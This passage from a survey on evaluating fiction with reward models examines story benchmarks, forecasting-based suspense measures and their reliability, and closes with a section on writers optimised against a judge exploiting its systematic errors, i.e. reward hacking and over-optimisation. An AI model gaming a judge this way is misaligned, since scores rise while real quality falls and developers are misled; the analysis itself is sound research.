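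- In 230 sets, models again wrote all four stories, but the four scoring models disagreed strongly, so people ranked the stories themselves.
- In 509 sets, one story was by a person and three were by models. Xia and colleagues assumed that the human story was best and asked annotators to confirm it. They dropped another 91 sets where the annotators were unsure.

People had some part in every label, but they ranked the stories from scratch in only a fifth of the sets. In the rest, they saw a proposed ranking first. Someone who sees a reasonable ranking may approve it even if they would have chosen a different story on their own.

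One result suggests that this matters. Xia and colleagues also tested a prompted judge that scored each story separately, though they don't name its language model in their description of the test. The judge picked the labelled winner in 94% of the sets that contained only model-written stories, but in 54% of the sets where the human story was the winner (chance is 25% in both). Weighted by the number of sets of each kind, its overall accuracy was about 76%, slightly above StoryReward-Qwen's.

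The researchers took the 94% as evidence that the method is effective for judging model-written stories. But language models had proposed most of those labels, so another language model would be expected to agree with them. This can't explain the whole result, though. Even if the judge got all 394 model-ranked sets right, it must also have matched people on about 84% of the 230 sets that they ranked themselves.

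The human stories also help explain why some reward models did worse than chance. Three general-purpose models, QRM-Llama3.1-8B and two versions of InternLM2-Reward, scored between 14.9% and 21.3% on StoryRMB. Guessing would score about 25%, so these models must have tended to prefer the wrong stories. Xia and colleagues found that existing reward models did much worse on sets where the human-written story was the correct choice. A model that never chose the human story in those sets and guessed on the rest would score about 14%.

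StoryReward-Qwen did better than the other models on the sets where a human-written story was the winner, but lagged on the sets written entirely by models. Xia and colleagues suggest that it has trouble finding the best of several similar, high-quality drafts, which is what best-of-n requires.

Screenwriters provided GenRM's test labels, so those labels aren't circular. The source of its training labels is less clear. Li and colleagues describe the screenwriters' pairs in detail, but according to an appendix, models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled the training preferences. The 68.3% is therefore evidence that GenRM agrees with these experts, although language models may have supplied much of its training signal.

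### Why the three results can't be ranked

Neither raw accuracy nor distance from chance shows which of the three models is best, because their tests use different stories, labels and formats.

LitBench compares human stories that average 550 words, and its labels combine the votes of many Reddit users. StoryRMB's stories average about 3,000 words, and a judge can solve nearly half of its sets by spotting which story a human wrote. Li and colleagues' test uses continuations of a given plot, in pairs designed to differ in qualities such as dialogue and pacing. The highest accuracy a model can reach on each test also depends on how much its readers agree, so GenRM's 68% could be close to the maximum if the screenwriters often disagreed.

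Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the label on 60.0% of the screenwriters' pairs, 10 points above chance, and on 56.8% of StoryRMB's sets of four, 32 points above chance. Because one judge's margin over chance can vary this much between tests, ranking the three trained models would require running them all on the same stories with the same readers' labels.

### Testing on other kinds of writing

A reward model also has to work on texts unlike its training data, especially if it is trained on stories by people and will score drafts by a language model. Fein and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and ranking them with their best scalar model. Then 46 new readers from the United States and the United Kingdom compared the top-ranked and bottom-ranked story for each prompt, with 10 to 13 readers judging each pair.

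Readers chose the reward model's top-ranked draft out of 64 over its bottom-ranked one 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These drafts were the furthest apart in the ranking, so the preference for the top draft over a typical one is probably weaker. However, disagreement among readers would have pulled the result towards 50%, so the reward model may be somewhat better than the figure suggests. Even so, it was 78% accurate on human stories but only slightly better than chance on model-written ones.

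#### Learning from expert edits

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained their Writing Quality Reward Model on 1,000 pairs of paragraphs of 150 to 400 words. Each pair contained a paragraph written by a language model and a version that a professional writer had edited to remove faults such as clichés and redundancy. The researchers treated the edited version as better, and used both this ranking and quality scores from 1 to 10 in training.

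Their benchmark combines five sets of pairs. Their best model averaged 74.3% across the five sets, and chance is 50% on each. Fein and colleagues later ran their LitBench model on the same sets.

| Test set | What it compares | Writing Quality Reward Model | LitBench model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human and model writing | 99.8% | 50.2% |
| Art or Artifice | Longer stories by people and models | 80.6% | 47.2% |
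| LAMP | Model paragraphs, before and after editing | 72.6% | 47.8% |
| Style Mimic | Award-winning authors and trained writers imitating them | 67.3% | 66.8% |
| LM Arena | Model answers that members of the public compared | 51.0% | 53.8% |

The average weights each set equally and hides how much the results vary. The Writing Quality Reward Model was almost perfect at telling human writing from model writing, but no better than chance at predicting the public's preferences between two model answers. Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector not designed to judge quality, averaged 65.0% on the same benchmark. It was right every time on Synthetic Mirror and close to chance on Style Mimic and LM Arena.

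The LitBench model matched the Writing Quality Reward Model on Style Mimic, the only set in which people wrote both texts, but was at or near chance on the other four. This fits its training data, which included only stories that people had posted. The Writing Quality Reward Model also failed to transfer to StoryRMB, where it scored 24.0%, about the same as guessing, though the stories there were roughly ten times as long as the paragraphs it was trained on.

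Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested their reward model with nine professional writers, who ranked a language model's first draft against two edited versions of it. Across pairs of these texts, the writers agreed with the reward model 66% of the time. An individual writer agreed only 55% of the time when the reward model's scores differed by half a point or less, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. A developer could therefore ignore small differences in score. The texts were short passages of fiction, non-fiction and marketing, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the reward model judges a whole plot.

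#### General reward models on creative writing

WritingPreferenceBench, from *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025), tests general reward models on several kinds of writing. Twenty language models responded to prompts for pieces ranging from eulogies to suspense stories, and trained annotators scored the responses from 0 to 3. The researchers paired responses whose scores differed by at least one point if two of three annotators agreed on which was better. This produced 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs.

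Four scalar reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy and 14 prompted judges averaged 53.9%, where chance is 50%. Ying and colleagues contrast these results with accuracy of around 95% on RewardBench, a general benchmark where the worse answer often has a factual error or a safety problem. They conclude that the usual training teaches reward models to find errors more than to recognise good writing.

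The 81.8% reported for generative reward models is the English score of a single model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. Two other models in the same family scored 56.8% and 62.5% in English, so writing out the reasoning doesn't by itself explain the best result. Two of the four scalar models have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which may be a copying error.

A high score on this benchmark could also partly reflect a preference for longer text. Ying and colleagues describe the paired responses as matched for length, as does *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which reuses 263 of the pairs. But in the full English set, preferred responses average 1,450 words and rejected ones 840. A few very long responses account for part of the gap, since the medians are 962 and 792.

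### What a preference score says about suspense

None of these projects reports a separate suspense or surprise score that the researchers checked against readers.

Suspense can affect a model's overall score or verdict only as far as it affected the labels. Suppose readers prefer the more suspenseful story in 65% of pairs, and a reward model picks the preferred story 75% of the time, with errors unrelated to suspense. It will pick the more suspenseful story when it is right about a pair of the first kind or wrong about a pair where readers preferred the calmer story:

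0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.575

A model that is 75% accurate on preference would then be only 57.5% accurate on suspense. The real figure would be higher if the model weighted suspense more heavily than readers do, and lower if it weighted suspense less heavily.

Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs of stories from LitBench and found that the preferred stories often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour. They also trained a small program to find features that distinguished preferred stories from rejected ones. Preferred stories tended to have more of the protagonist's inner thoughts, more self-referential storytelling and more witty or dark dialogue, while sustained first-person narration was more common in rejected ones. Suspense wasn't among the ten features they list, and a simple model using all the features reached only 61.2% accuracy. A reward model trained on these labels could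 therefore learn to give higher scores to stories with twists, but also to stories with jokes.

StoryRMB divides its test sets into groups for coherence, creativity, characterisation, fluency and relevance, and reports results for each group. Xia and colleagues put a set in the creativity group if creativity most separated the winner from the other stories. StoryReward gives each story an overall score, not a separate score for each quality. StoryReward-Qwen's 78.8% on the creativity group therefore means that it usually gave the winner the highest overall score. StoryRMB has no group for suspense or surprise.

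GenRM comes closest to separate judgements, because it writes an analysis before its verdict and may discuss pacing or emotional engagement. But Li and colleagues rewarded only the final choice during reinforcement learning. If GenRM praised the suspense in a story that had none, it would still receive a reward of +1 for choosing the story labelled as preferred. The 68.3% therefore isn't evidence that its comments on suspense are sensible, though they may be.

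A developer who wanted a suspense score would need to ask readers about suspense itself. Some studies collect ratings of individual qualities on a small scale. In *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026), readers rated how surprising a story's ending was separately from how engaging or complex the story was. Three readers rated each of 80 continuations, half of which were for suspense stories. Eighty continuations are far too few for training, and three readers may not give a reliable average for surprise, because earlier annotators agreed very little about it.

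The most informative test pairs would be those in which readers liked one story better but found the other more suspenseful. If a model had learned only overall preference, it would tend to choose the less suspenseful one.

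## Measuring suspense from a model's predictions of what comes next

A prompted judge reads a twist before scoring it, and a reward model trained on overall preference may never learn to recognise suspense. Forecasting measures use a language model's predictions instead of its ratings. A program gives the model the first part of a story, has it predict what follows, and compares the predictions with the real text. This needs no preference labels, and the model can't use a twist it hasn't reached, unless the story was in its training data.

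Researchers have had models predict what comes one word, one sentence or three pages ahead, or how the story ends. The distance matters because a sentence can be hard to predict even when the story's ending is obvious.

### One sentence ahead

Wilmot and Keller began this line of work in 2020, using the 200 Reddit stories whose tension five workers had marked sentence by sentence. They built a model on GPT, OpenAI's 2018 language model. It turns each sentence, in the context of the story so far, into a long list of numbers called a representation. They trained it partly to pick the true next sentence from a batch of about a hundred. One version was right 54% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance.

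They computed four measures from the model and compared each with the readers' curves on 100 test stories.

| Measure | What it computes at each sentence | Average correlation with a reader (Spearman's ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise, from probability | How improbable the sentence was, −ln P | 0.52 |
| Surprise, from representations | How far the representation moved from the previous sentence | 0.50 |
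| Uncertainty reduction, from probability | How much the sentence narrowed the range of likely next sentences | 0.09 |
| Uncertainty reduction, from representations | How far the representation is expected to move at the next sentence | 0.71 |

The average correlation between two readers was also 0.71. To compute the last measure, the model generates 100 possible next sentences, and the program averages their distances from the current one, weighting each by its probability:

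expected movement = Σ P(next sentence) × distance(current sentence, next sentence)

In the mystery of the missing will, suppose the lawyer asks the niece to read out the two pages she skipped. The model assigns a 70% chance to her reading them calmly, which is a distance of 2 from the current sentence, and a 30% chance to her throwing the book on the fire, which is a distance of 8. The expected movement is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8. If a calm reading were the only possibility, it would be 2.

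This is Ely and colleagues' definition of suspense, but with representations of sentences instead of the probabilities of outcomes. This lets a program score any story, but a representation can also change because the scene moves from a kitchen to a railway station, even if nobody's fate is at stake. Wilmot and Keller tried to account for stakes by giving more weight to emotional sentences, especially negative ones. This lowered the best measure's correlation on the development stories from 0.70 to 0.60.

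The 0.71 correlation may also be partly due to an upward trend in the readers' curves. These tend to climb because they are running totals and readers marked more increases than decreases. The model's values are not running totals, but to correlate this well they must tend to climb too. They could climb because tension builds, or because the representations change as more text accumulates. A baseline that only counted sentences would help to separate the two explanations. Wilmot and Keller's simple baselines compared neighbouring sentences or scored sentiment, and none used a sentence's position.

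In the second test, the model had to find five major turning points in film synopses. Its best version missed by 7.8 on average, on a scale adjusted for the length of the synopsis. A rule from screenwriting theory that uses only how far through the film each point should fall did slightly better, missing by 7.5. People missed by 4.3.

Wilmot and Keller think the model most likely picks up wording that accompanies dramatic changes, because it has no higher-level understanding of events. They suggest testing this by reordering sentences or adding an opening summary that gives the plot away.

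### Twenty words or three pages ahead

*Can language models predict the next twist in a story?*, by the literary scholar Ted Underwood, focuses more on plot and less on wording. Underwood had GPT-3.5 work through novels about 900 words at a time. At each step, it received a recap and a new passage, summarised the passage and predicted what would happen next. A program then measured how much the prediction differed in meaning from GPT-3.5's summary of the next passage. Comparing predictions with summaries keeps style out of the result. Otherwise, a model might fail to predict Jane Austen's next sentence only because it imitates her style badly.

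Underwood then made his own predictions for two novels he knew nothing about. Over 51 passages, his errors correlated with the model's at 0.41, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.62. Some of this correlation may come from differences between the two books, since he found that some books are easier than others for both people and models to predict. A correlation within each book would be better evidence. The program also compared both sets of predictions with the same automatic summaries, so an odd summary would have made both look wrong. His test measures what a reader can predict, which may differ from what a reader feels.

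Underwood also tried the measure on *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, which first appeared in magazine instalments. The model's predictions were worse at the ends of instalments, where Conan Doyle left his cliffhangers, than at other chapter breaks. He calls this a cherry-picked example and didn't find the pattern in all seven serialised novels he checked. He warns that a chapter break may switch to another set of characters, which makes the next passage hard to predict without creating any suspense.

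*Surprising narrative events elicit convergent responses in the brain* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, University of Chicago, 2025) compared a language model's predictions with the surprise people reported. Thirty people listened to each of two stories and moved a slider whenever their surprise changed. Llama-3.1-8B received the same stories one word at a time and, after each word, generated 30 continuations of 20 words each. The researchers compared the average internal representation of these continuations with that of the real text. They then averaged both this measure and the listeners' surprise ratings over each event in the story.

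| Story | Events | Correlation when predicting 20 words | Correlation when predicting 1 word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paranoia" | 61 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| "How to Draw" | 36 | 0.69 | −0.46 |

All four correlations were statistically significant, but when the model predicted a single word, they ran in opposite directions in the two stories. This fits the finding that perplexity, which also works one word at a time, is a poor guide to readers' ratings. When the model predicted 10 to 30 words, the direction was the same in both stories. However, the size of the correlation differed widely between them, and two stories are too few to show how well the relation would hold for others.

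### Writers' sentences compared with models' sentences

If forecasting measures capture a quality of good fiction, professional writing should be harder to predict than generated writing. Sui (2026), who is also the first author of *Spoiler Alert*, tested this on 28 open-weight models in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*. Each model read a human story up to some point and wrote a continuation as long as the author's next sentence. The same model then scored how surprising each text was by its average −ln P, which was typically two to four times as high for the author's sentence.

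Most of that gap arose because each model scored its own text, and models tend to assign high probability to what they generate. When Sui had a separate Llama model rescore the continuations from four of the models, human sentences were still more surprising, but only by a factor of 1.02 to 1.16.

A second measure held up better. It compares the probability of each word given the whole story so far with its probability given only the sentence it belongs to:

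dependence on context = average of ln P(word | story so far) − ln P(word | this sentence so far)

The outside scorer's median for *New Yorker* stories was 1.31, which means the preceding story made each word about 3.7 times as probable. Its medians for the four models' continuations were between 1.73 and 1.93, which means each word became 5.6 to 6.9 times as probable, so the models' sentences followed more closely from what the story had already established.

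Training models to follow instructions usually widened the gap between human and model surprise under self-scoring. For the smallest Gemma model, the ratio of human to model surprise rose from 2.2 to 3.9, but it hardly changed for Llama and Mistral. Sui also found that less predictable continuations got slightly higher quality scores, with average correlations of about 0.1. The quality scores came from Chakrabarty and colleagues' Writing Quality Reward Model, not from readers.

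Next-sentence measures can't detect a story that reveals its ending early and then wanders through unexpected details. Sui and colleagues designed the 100-Endings measure for that case.

### One hundred endings at each sentence

Sui and colleagues score a story in four steps:

1. A program splits the story into sentences and selects the boundaries from 10% to 99% of the way through, skipping those that follow very short sentences.
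2. At each boundary, Qwen3-32B reads the text so far and describes how the story will end. It does this 100 separate times, with a setting that makes its answers vary.
3. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, compares each prediction with the real remainder of the story and answers yes if they match or no if they don't.
4. The no-rate at that boundary is the number of "no" answers divided by 100.

If 85 of the 100 predictions fail, the no-rate is 0.85. A story's mean no-rate is the average over all its boundaries, and its late no-rate is the average over those in the last fifth. Scoring one story takes about three minutes on an Nvidia H200 data-centre chip. When the researchers repeated the whole process four times on the same 32 stories, the average no-rate varied by about 0.001.

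The no-rates also form a curve. The inflection rate is the share of boundaries at which the smoothed curve reverses at an angle of 60 degrees or less, after the program scales the curve to fit a square. In "Poor Girl" by Ludmilla Petrushevskaya, the no-rate averages 0.925 and barely changes, and the inflection rate is 0.048. In Joy Williams's "The Fellow", a surreal story with a talking dog and a writer lost in a flood, the average no-rate is only 0.403 but the inflection rate is 0.339. Each small revelation briefly makes the ending easier to guess, until the next one overturns the guess. Stories with more boundaries tend to have higher inflection rates (a correlation of 0.59), so Sui and colleagues treat the rate as a secondary statistic.

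### Magazine stories and generated stories

The researchers compared fiction from *The New Yorker*, two collections of amateur stories, and stories by the ten leading models on EQ-Bench. They also applied EQ-Bench's rubric to the human stories of 2,000 to 3,000 words.

| Source | Stories | EQ-Bench score (of 100) | Mean no-rate | Late no-rate | Inflection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 261 | 78.6 | 0.765 | 0.607 | 0.200 |
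| Tell Me a Story (amateur, curated) | 100 | 60.9 | 0.693 | 0.311 | 0.128 |
| StoryStar (amateur, uncurated) | 100 | 45.8 | 0.656 | 0.375 | 0.166 |
| Ten leading models | 320 | 81.9 | 0.630 | 0.215 | 0.106 |

The magazine ranks first on all three forecasting statistics and the models rank last, but the models rank first on EQ-Bench, where the three that the researchers report separately (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) score from 82 to 84. The magazine's EQ-Bench average is 3.3 points below that of the ten models. This gap may partly be chance, because the margin of error for the magazine's average is 4.3 points in one of the paper's tables and 2.8 in another.

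#### Length

The magazine's stories average 3,365 words and the models' 1,367. A longer story may be harder to predict simply because it has room for more events. The models' mean no-rate was 0.135 below the magazine's before Sui and colleagues adjusted for length with a regression, and still 0.10 to 0.12 below it afterward. They also sorted all the stories into four groups by length.

| Words | Number of magazine and model stories | Mean no-rate, magazine and models | Late no-rate, magazine and models |
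|---|---|---|---|
| 94–1,070 | 6 and 151 | 0.587 and 0.636 | 0.328 and 0.177 |
| 1,070–1,789 | 26 and 107 | 0.706 and 0.633 | 0.325 and 0.222 |
| 1,789–3,125 | 69 and 57 | 0.759 and 0.618 | 0.551 and 0.295 |
| 3,125–4,977 | 160 and 5 | 0.784 and 0.534 | 0.687 and 0.307 |

As the researchers point out, the magazine stories have a higher late no-rate than the model stories in every group. But the difference is 0.15 and 0.10 in the two shortest groups, which contain four-fifths of the model stories, compared with 0.39 overall. The overall difference is mostly between long magazine stories and short model stories. Grouping the stories by number of sentences leaves a larger difference, from 0.16 in the shortest group to 0.40 in the longest.

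Story length can also affect the no-rate through the matching step, where Qwen3-8B sees at most the next 2,000 words of the real story. In a magazine story of average length, this limit excludes the ending until the forecaster has read about 40% of the text, so a correct early prediction could count as a failure. A generated story of average length is too short for this to happen. The limit doesn't affect the late no-rate, because no story exceeds 5,000 words and at most 1,000 remain by then. Magazine stories under 2,000 words, which the limit never affects, have a mean no-rate of 0.696, about halfway between the averages for the models and the magazine.

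#### Genre

Genre explains 2.8% of the variation among the magazine's stories, no more than chance would produce. The magazine's stories and the models' stories have different genre labels, so only a few categories can be matched. Love stories averaged 0.746 in the magazine and 0.564 in the models' romance categories, a clear difference. Horror stories averaged 0.680 in the magazine and 0.665 among the models' stories, but the magazine had only five.

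#### Prestige

Sui and colleagues' first evidence for the measure is that it ranks the four sources in a plausible order. Calling the order plausible assumes that a prestigious magazine publishes tenser stories. Its editors choose fiction for many reasons, including prose, character and subject, and a quiet literary story may hold less tension than a competent amateur thriller. Any statistic on which the magazine scores highest, including word count, would pass the same test. The uncurated amateur stories also have higher late no-rates and inflection rates than the curated ones, which reverses the expected order. The researchers accept that the ordering is indirect evidence, and they also tested the measure on readers.

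### Open endings and wrong predictions

The no-rate counts failed predictions, which is different from counting the outcomes that still seem possible. Suppose the forecaster reads the mystery of the will up to the last chapter, and 79 of its 100 predictions name the lawyer, 20 the niece and one a burglar. The no-rate before the last chapter is 0.80 if the niece turns out to have the will, 0.99 if the burglar has it, and 0.21 if the lawyer has it. But the text up to that point is the same in all three versions, so the reader's tension up to there must be the same too.

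If all 100 predictions named the lawyer but the niece had the will, the no-rate would be 1, even though the forecaster predicted only one outcome. A reader with the same expectation would be surprised at the end but not uncertain before it.

One of the researchers' checks suggests that this distinction matters for the comparison with the magazine. They had two other models rate the variety of the predicted endings on a five-point scale, and the averages were almost the same for magazine and generated stories (3.04 and 2.98 from one judge, 3.92 for both from the other). Sui and colleagues take this as evidence that the difference in no-rates comes from how tightly a story constrains where it can go, not from how varied the predictions are. Qwen may instead have been about equally unsure of both kinds of ending and more often wrong about the magazine's. The variety ratings are too coarse to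 show which explanation is right.

#### Incoherent stories

The burglar's ending gets the highest no-rate of the three because nothing in the story prepares for it. The measure therefore can't reward post-dictability, which Bissell and colleagues treat as a separate criterion from predictability. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025) similarly criticizes Wilmot and Keller's measure for capturing unpredictability but not whether the story is coherent in retrospect.

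Sui and colleagues reply that unpredictability is necessary for tension but not sufficient. They accept that an incoherent story can score high, recommend using the no-rate alongside a benchmark of general writing quality, and say that distinguishing compelling stories from merely erratic ones is an open problem. A quality benchmark would help with garbled prose, but it may not catch the burglar, since a judge that rewards pistols and tears could score the burglar highly too.

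#### Tension without unpredictability

Suspense may not require unpredictability. *Romeo and Juliet*, which Wilmot and Keller discuss, announces the lovers' deaths in its prologue, so a competent forecaster would nearly always predict them. In Brewer and Lichtenstein's sniper story, a reader who sees the danger can guess the outcome and still feel suspense while Charles walks to the window. A low no-rate would count against both stories. Sui and colleagues' definition deliberately excludes some of these cases, because it concerns whether the ending stays uncertain, not the kind of suspense thrillers create.

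### Five readers and six stories

Sui and colleagues had five humanities scholars rate the tension of six generated stories. The average ratings correlated with the no-rate at a Spearman's ρ of 0.657. With six stories, ρ must reach 0.886 to be significant at the two-sided 5% level, and the researchers' interval for the correlation runs from −0.50 to 1.00. They say they don't present the correlation as significant. The same value over ten stories would just have reached significance.

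| Story, by length and writer | Mean no-rate | Average rating (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Short, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.865 | 2.6 |
| Long, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.858 | 4.8 |
| Long, GPT-5.2 | 0.694 | 3.0 |
| Short, Kimi K2 | 0.685 | 2.2 |
| Long, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.527 | 1.4 |
| Short, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.449 | 2.4 |

The top two stories have almost the same no-rate, but their ratings are 2.2 points apart. The measure misordered four of the 15 pairs. The no-rates in those four pairs differ by 0.01, 0.08, 0.17 and 0.24. Sui and colleagues describe all four as close, but the last two differences are larger than the 0.135 between the magazine and the leading models, so by that standard two of the mistakes are sizeable. The measure correctly ordered the five most widely separated pairs.

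The ratings are also closer in meaning to the no-rate than the word "tension" suggests. The instructions told annotators to consider whether the story kept them uncertain about how it would end, and not to rate suspense "in the thriller sense". Sui and colleagues cite as support for the measure that several annotators explained their ratings in terms of predictability, although, they write, nothing in the instructions mentioned prediction. But on the rating scale, a story earned a 2 if "the second half is largely predictable" and a 4 if only the last beats became predictable. The study therefore tests whether scholars and Qwen agree about which stories are predictable. Testing whether less predictable stories feel more tense would require readers to rate what they felt.

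### How well the match judge agrees with people

The no-rate also depends on Qwen3-8B's yes-or-no verdicts, which match people's verdicts less often than people match each other. Two of the three annotators judged each of the 600 predicted endings, and they agreed on 423 of them (70.5%, with a kappa of 0.395). Across all 600, Qwen agreed with individual annotators 62.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.257. Sui and colleagues conclude that Qwen performs almost like another annotator because they compare the 70.5% with its 68.3% agreement with the human majority, but the 68.3% covers only the 423 endings on which both annotators agreed.

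A fair comparison for Qwen's 68.3% is how often a third person would agree with two annotators who already agree with each other. With two possible verdicts, three people either all agree or split two to one, and in a split, only one of the three pairs agrees. If the annotators are interchangeable and any two agree on 70.5% of endings, all three would agree on 55.8%. A third person would then match an agreeing pair 79% of the time (55.8 divided by 70.5), about 11 points more often than Qwen did.

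Some of Qwen's disagreement with the annotators may come from its instructions. The annotators could say yes only if the specific event they read in the prediction happened, and the main text of the paper describes the same standard for Qwen. But the published prompt is looser and lets Qwen accept a prediction with similar types of events or a matching emotional arc. Qwen said yes to 88 endings that both annotators rejected, and no to 46 that both accepted. For a story about a lighthouse keeper in which nobody dies, Qwen accepted a prediction that the narrator finds him curled in his chair with the light out. Both annotators rejected it.

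Qwen agreed with people least in the last third of the stories, with a kappa of only 0.271, although people agreed with each other most there, with a kappa of 0.495. The late no-rate, which shows the largest difference between the magazine and the models, therefore relies on Qwen's least reliable verdicts. Errors would matter less if they were equally common in both groups, but nobody has checked whether they are, because all six stories in the study were generated. The researchers say the task was demanding and the annotators had little training, and they expect more practice to raise agreement among people and between people and Qwen.

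### What the forecaster already knows

A model trained on a story may have memorized its ending. Claude Sonnet can outline Shirley Jackson's "The Lottery" from its title alone, and the story-planning pipeline that Sui and colleagues tested with 100-Endings relies on this ability. A model that had memorized the stoning could predict it from the first page, so the no-rate would be low even though the story's last part surprised Brewer and Ohtsuka's readers more than any other part in their study.

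Underwood checked whether memorisation improved GPT-3.5's predictions on 25 novels. He compared its prediction errors with its ability to fill in missing character names, a common test of whether a model has memorised a book. Better recall was not associated with better predictions, though he considers 25 novels too few for a firm conclusion. In the next-sentence study, Sui argues that memorisation would make human stories look more predictable than they are, so the true difference between human and generated stories would be larger than the measured one. The same reasoning applies to the magazine's no-rates. This argument doesn't help when comparing two published stories, because the model may have memorised only one of them, but comparisons between newly generated drafts avoid the problem.

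A no-rate depends on the forecaster as well as the story, and a better forecaster would produce lower no-rates for the same stories. Sui and colleagues acknowledge the concern that they may be measuring a model's idiosyncrasies. They answer that they used Qwen3 only to evaluate stories, not to write them, and that the measure ranks the human collections in a plausible order. That separation prevents a model from forecasting its own stories, which inflated the raw gap in Sui's earlier study. But models trained on similar text may also invent similar plots. Qwen3 could predict another model's ending because it would have written the same one, while a reader who had seen little generated fiction might not guess it.

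*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) separates these two kinds of predictability for individual words. It first scores a story with a base model, one that has had no training to follow instructions, to estimate how predictable the text is to anyone. It then subtracts that score from the fully trained model's score to measure how familiar training has made this kind of story to that family of models. All the no-rates that Sui and colleagues report come from Qwen3-32B. To separate the two kinds of predictability for endings, researchers could run forecasters from several families on the same stories and have readers stop partway and write down how they think each story will end.

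## Optimising a writer against the score, and detecting when it games the judge

All the automatic scores match readers' judgements only partly. Optimising a writing model against one of them improves the stories only as far as the score matches those judgements, and the optimisation itself can weaken the match.

### What choosing among drafts can gain

Suppose that a developer uses best-of-n and that, across drafts for one prompt, the judge's scores and the drafts' true quality are jointly normal with a correlation of r. A draft that scores one standard deviation above average is then, on average, r standard deviations above average in quality. The developer keeps the draft with the highest score, so

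expected gain in quality = r × m(n)

where m(n) is the expected highest value among n random draws from a standard normal distribution. The gain is in standard deviations of quality among the drafts.

| Judge's correlation with quality | 4 drafts (m = 1.03) | 16 drafts (m = 1.77) | 64 drafts (m = 2.34) | 1,000 drafts (m = 3.24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.72 | 1.24 | 1.64 | 2.27 |
| 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 1.13 |
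| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

A gain of 1.24 places the chosen draft above about 89% of drafts, a gain of 0.62 above 73%, and a gain of 0.04 above 51%. Improving the judge helps more than adding drafts. Choosing from 16 drafts with a judge whose correlation is 0.70 produces a larger gain than choosing from 1,000 with a judge whose correlation is half that.

The two lower correlations are roughly what Tutone and colleagues' judge achieved on human stories. Under the normal assumption, its τ of 0.23 for creativity corresponds to a correlation of 0.35, and its τ of 0.01 for surprise to 0.02. Both were measured against ratings from about two readers per story, so the correlations with quality itself could be higher.

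The formula also implies that a judge achieves a fraction r of the gain possible with a perfect judge. Landesberg's results for GPT-5 on chatbot answers come fairly close to this. Among answers to the same prompt, GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.27, and it achieved 21% of the possible gain. Ties explain part of the shortfall. Using its overall correlation of 0.47 would have predicted more than twice the actual share.

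The best available figure for generated stories is less encouraging. Readers preferred LitBench's highest-scoring draft of 64 to its lowest-scoring one 56.4% of the time. Assuming normal distributions, this is consistent with a correlation of only about 0.05 between the score and one reader's preferences, and a gain of 0.11 standard deviations from choosing the highest-scoring of 64 drafts. The score would correlate more strongly with readers' shared preferences, because each reader's choices include some noise.

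### Errors that a writer can produce at will

If a judge overrates stories that contain pistols and tears, a writing model can exploit that error every time by including them. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats the judge's errors as random.

Suppose one in 100 drafts of the missing-will mystery ends with the tearful burglar. The judge scores each of these drafts above all the others, although their quality is on average one standard deviation lower. Within each group, the judge's scores still correlate with quality at 0.70. The table shows the expected gain over an average draft without the burglar.

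| Drafts per prompt | Chance that at least one has the burglar | Gain if the burglar never appeared | Gain with the burglar in one draft in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.24 | 0.91 |
| 64 | 47% | 1.64 | 0.45 |
| 256 | 92% | 1.98 | −0.34 |

As the developer adds drafts, the judge's score keeps rising, but quality rises at first and then falls below its starting level. An ordinary accuracy test would hardly reveal the problem. Among 500 random pairs of drafts, only about ten would include a burglar, so misjudging all of them would lower the judge's accuracy by two percentage points.

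Reinforcement learning makes this worse. Whenever a draft in a group includes the burglar, that draft gets the highest reward, and the burglar becomes more likely to appear in later drafts. A fault that affected one draft in 100 can end up in nearly all of them.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall, known as over-optimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge texts at every stage would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human readers. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised writing models against the smaller ones. The scores given by the smaller models kept rising, while those given by the large model rose, levelled off and fell.

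They described the curves using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimised writer has moved from the original. It is the average, over texts by the optimised writer, of the natural logarithm of how many times more probable that writer makes the text than the original did. With d as the square root of this divergence, the large model's score followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

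reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constant α sets how fast the score improves at first, and β sets how quickly errors offset that gain. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger reward models and more preference data reduced the fall after the peak. The texts were answers to general instructions, and a model's scores stood in for readers' judgements, so the constants don't apply to fiction, though the shape of the curve may.

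Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that combining several reward models reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it, because the models shared some errors. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found a similar decline in output quality with methods that train a writer directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

### What optimisation has achieved, and who judged it

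Four experiments have optimised stories against the kinds of score described so far. People judged the results of three, and only models judged those of the fourth.

#### Choosing among 16 drafts with StoryReward

In Xia and colleagues' test with 16 drafts per premise, two annotators ranked the drafts independently, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. Each reward model then chose a draft, and the model whose choice the humans had ranked higher won the comparison. StoryReward, which reached 75% on the team's own benchmark, made the worse choice in fewer than 30% of cases.

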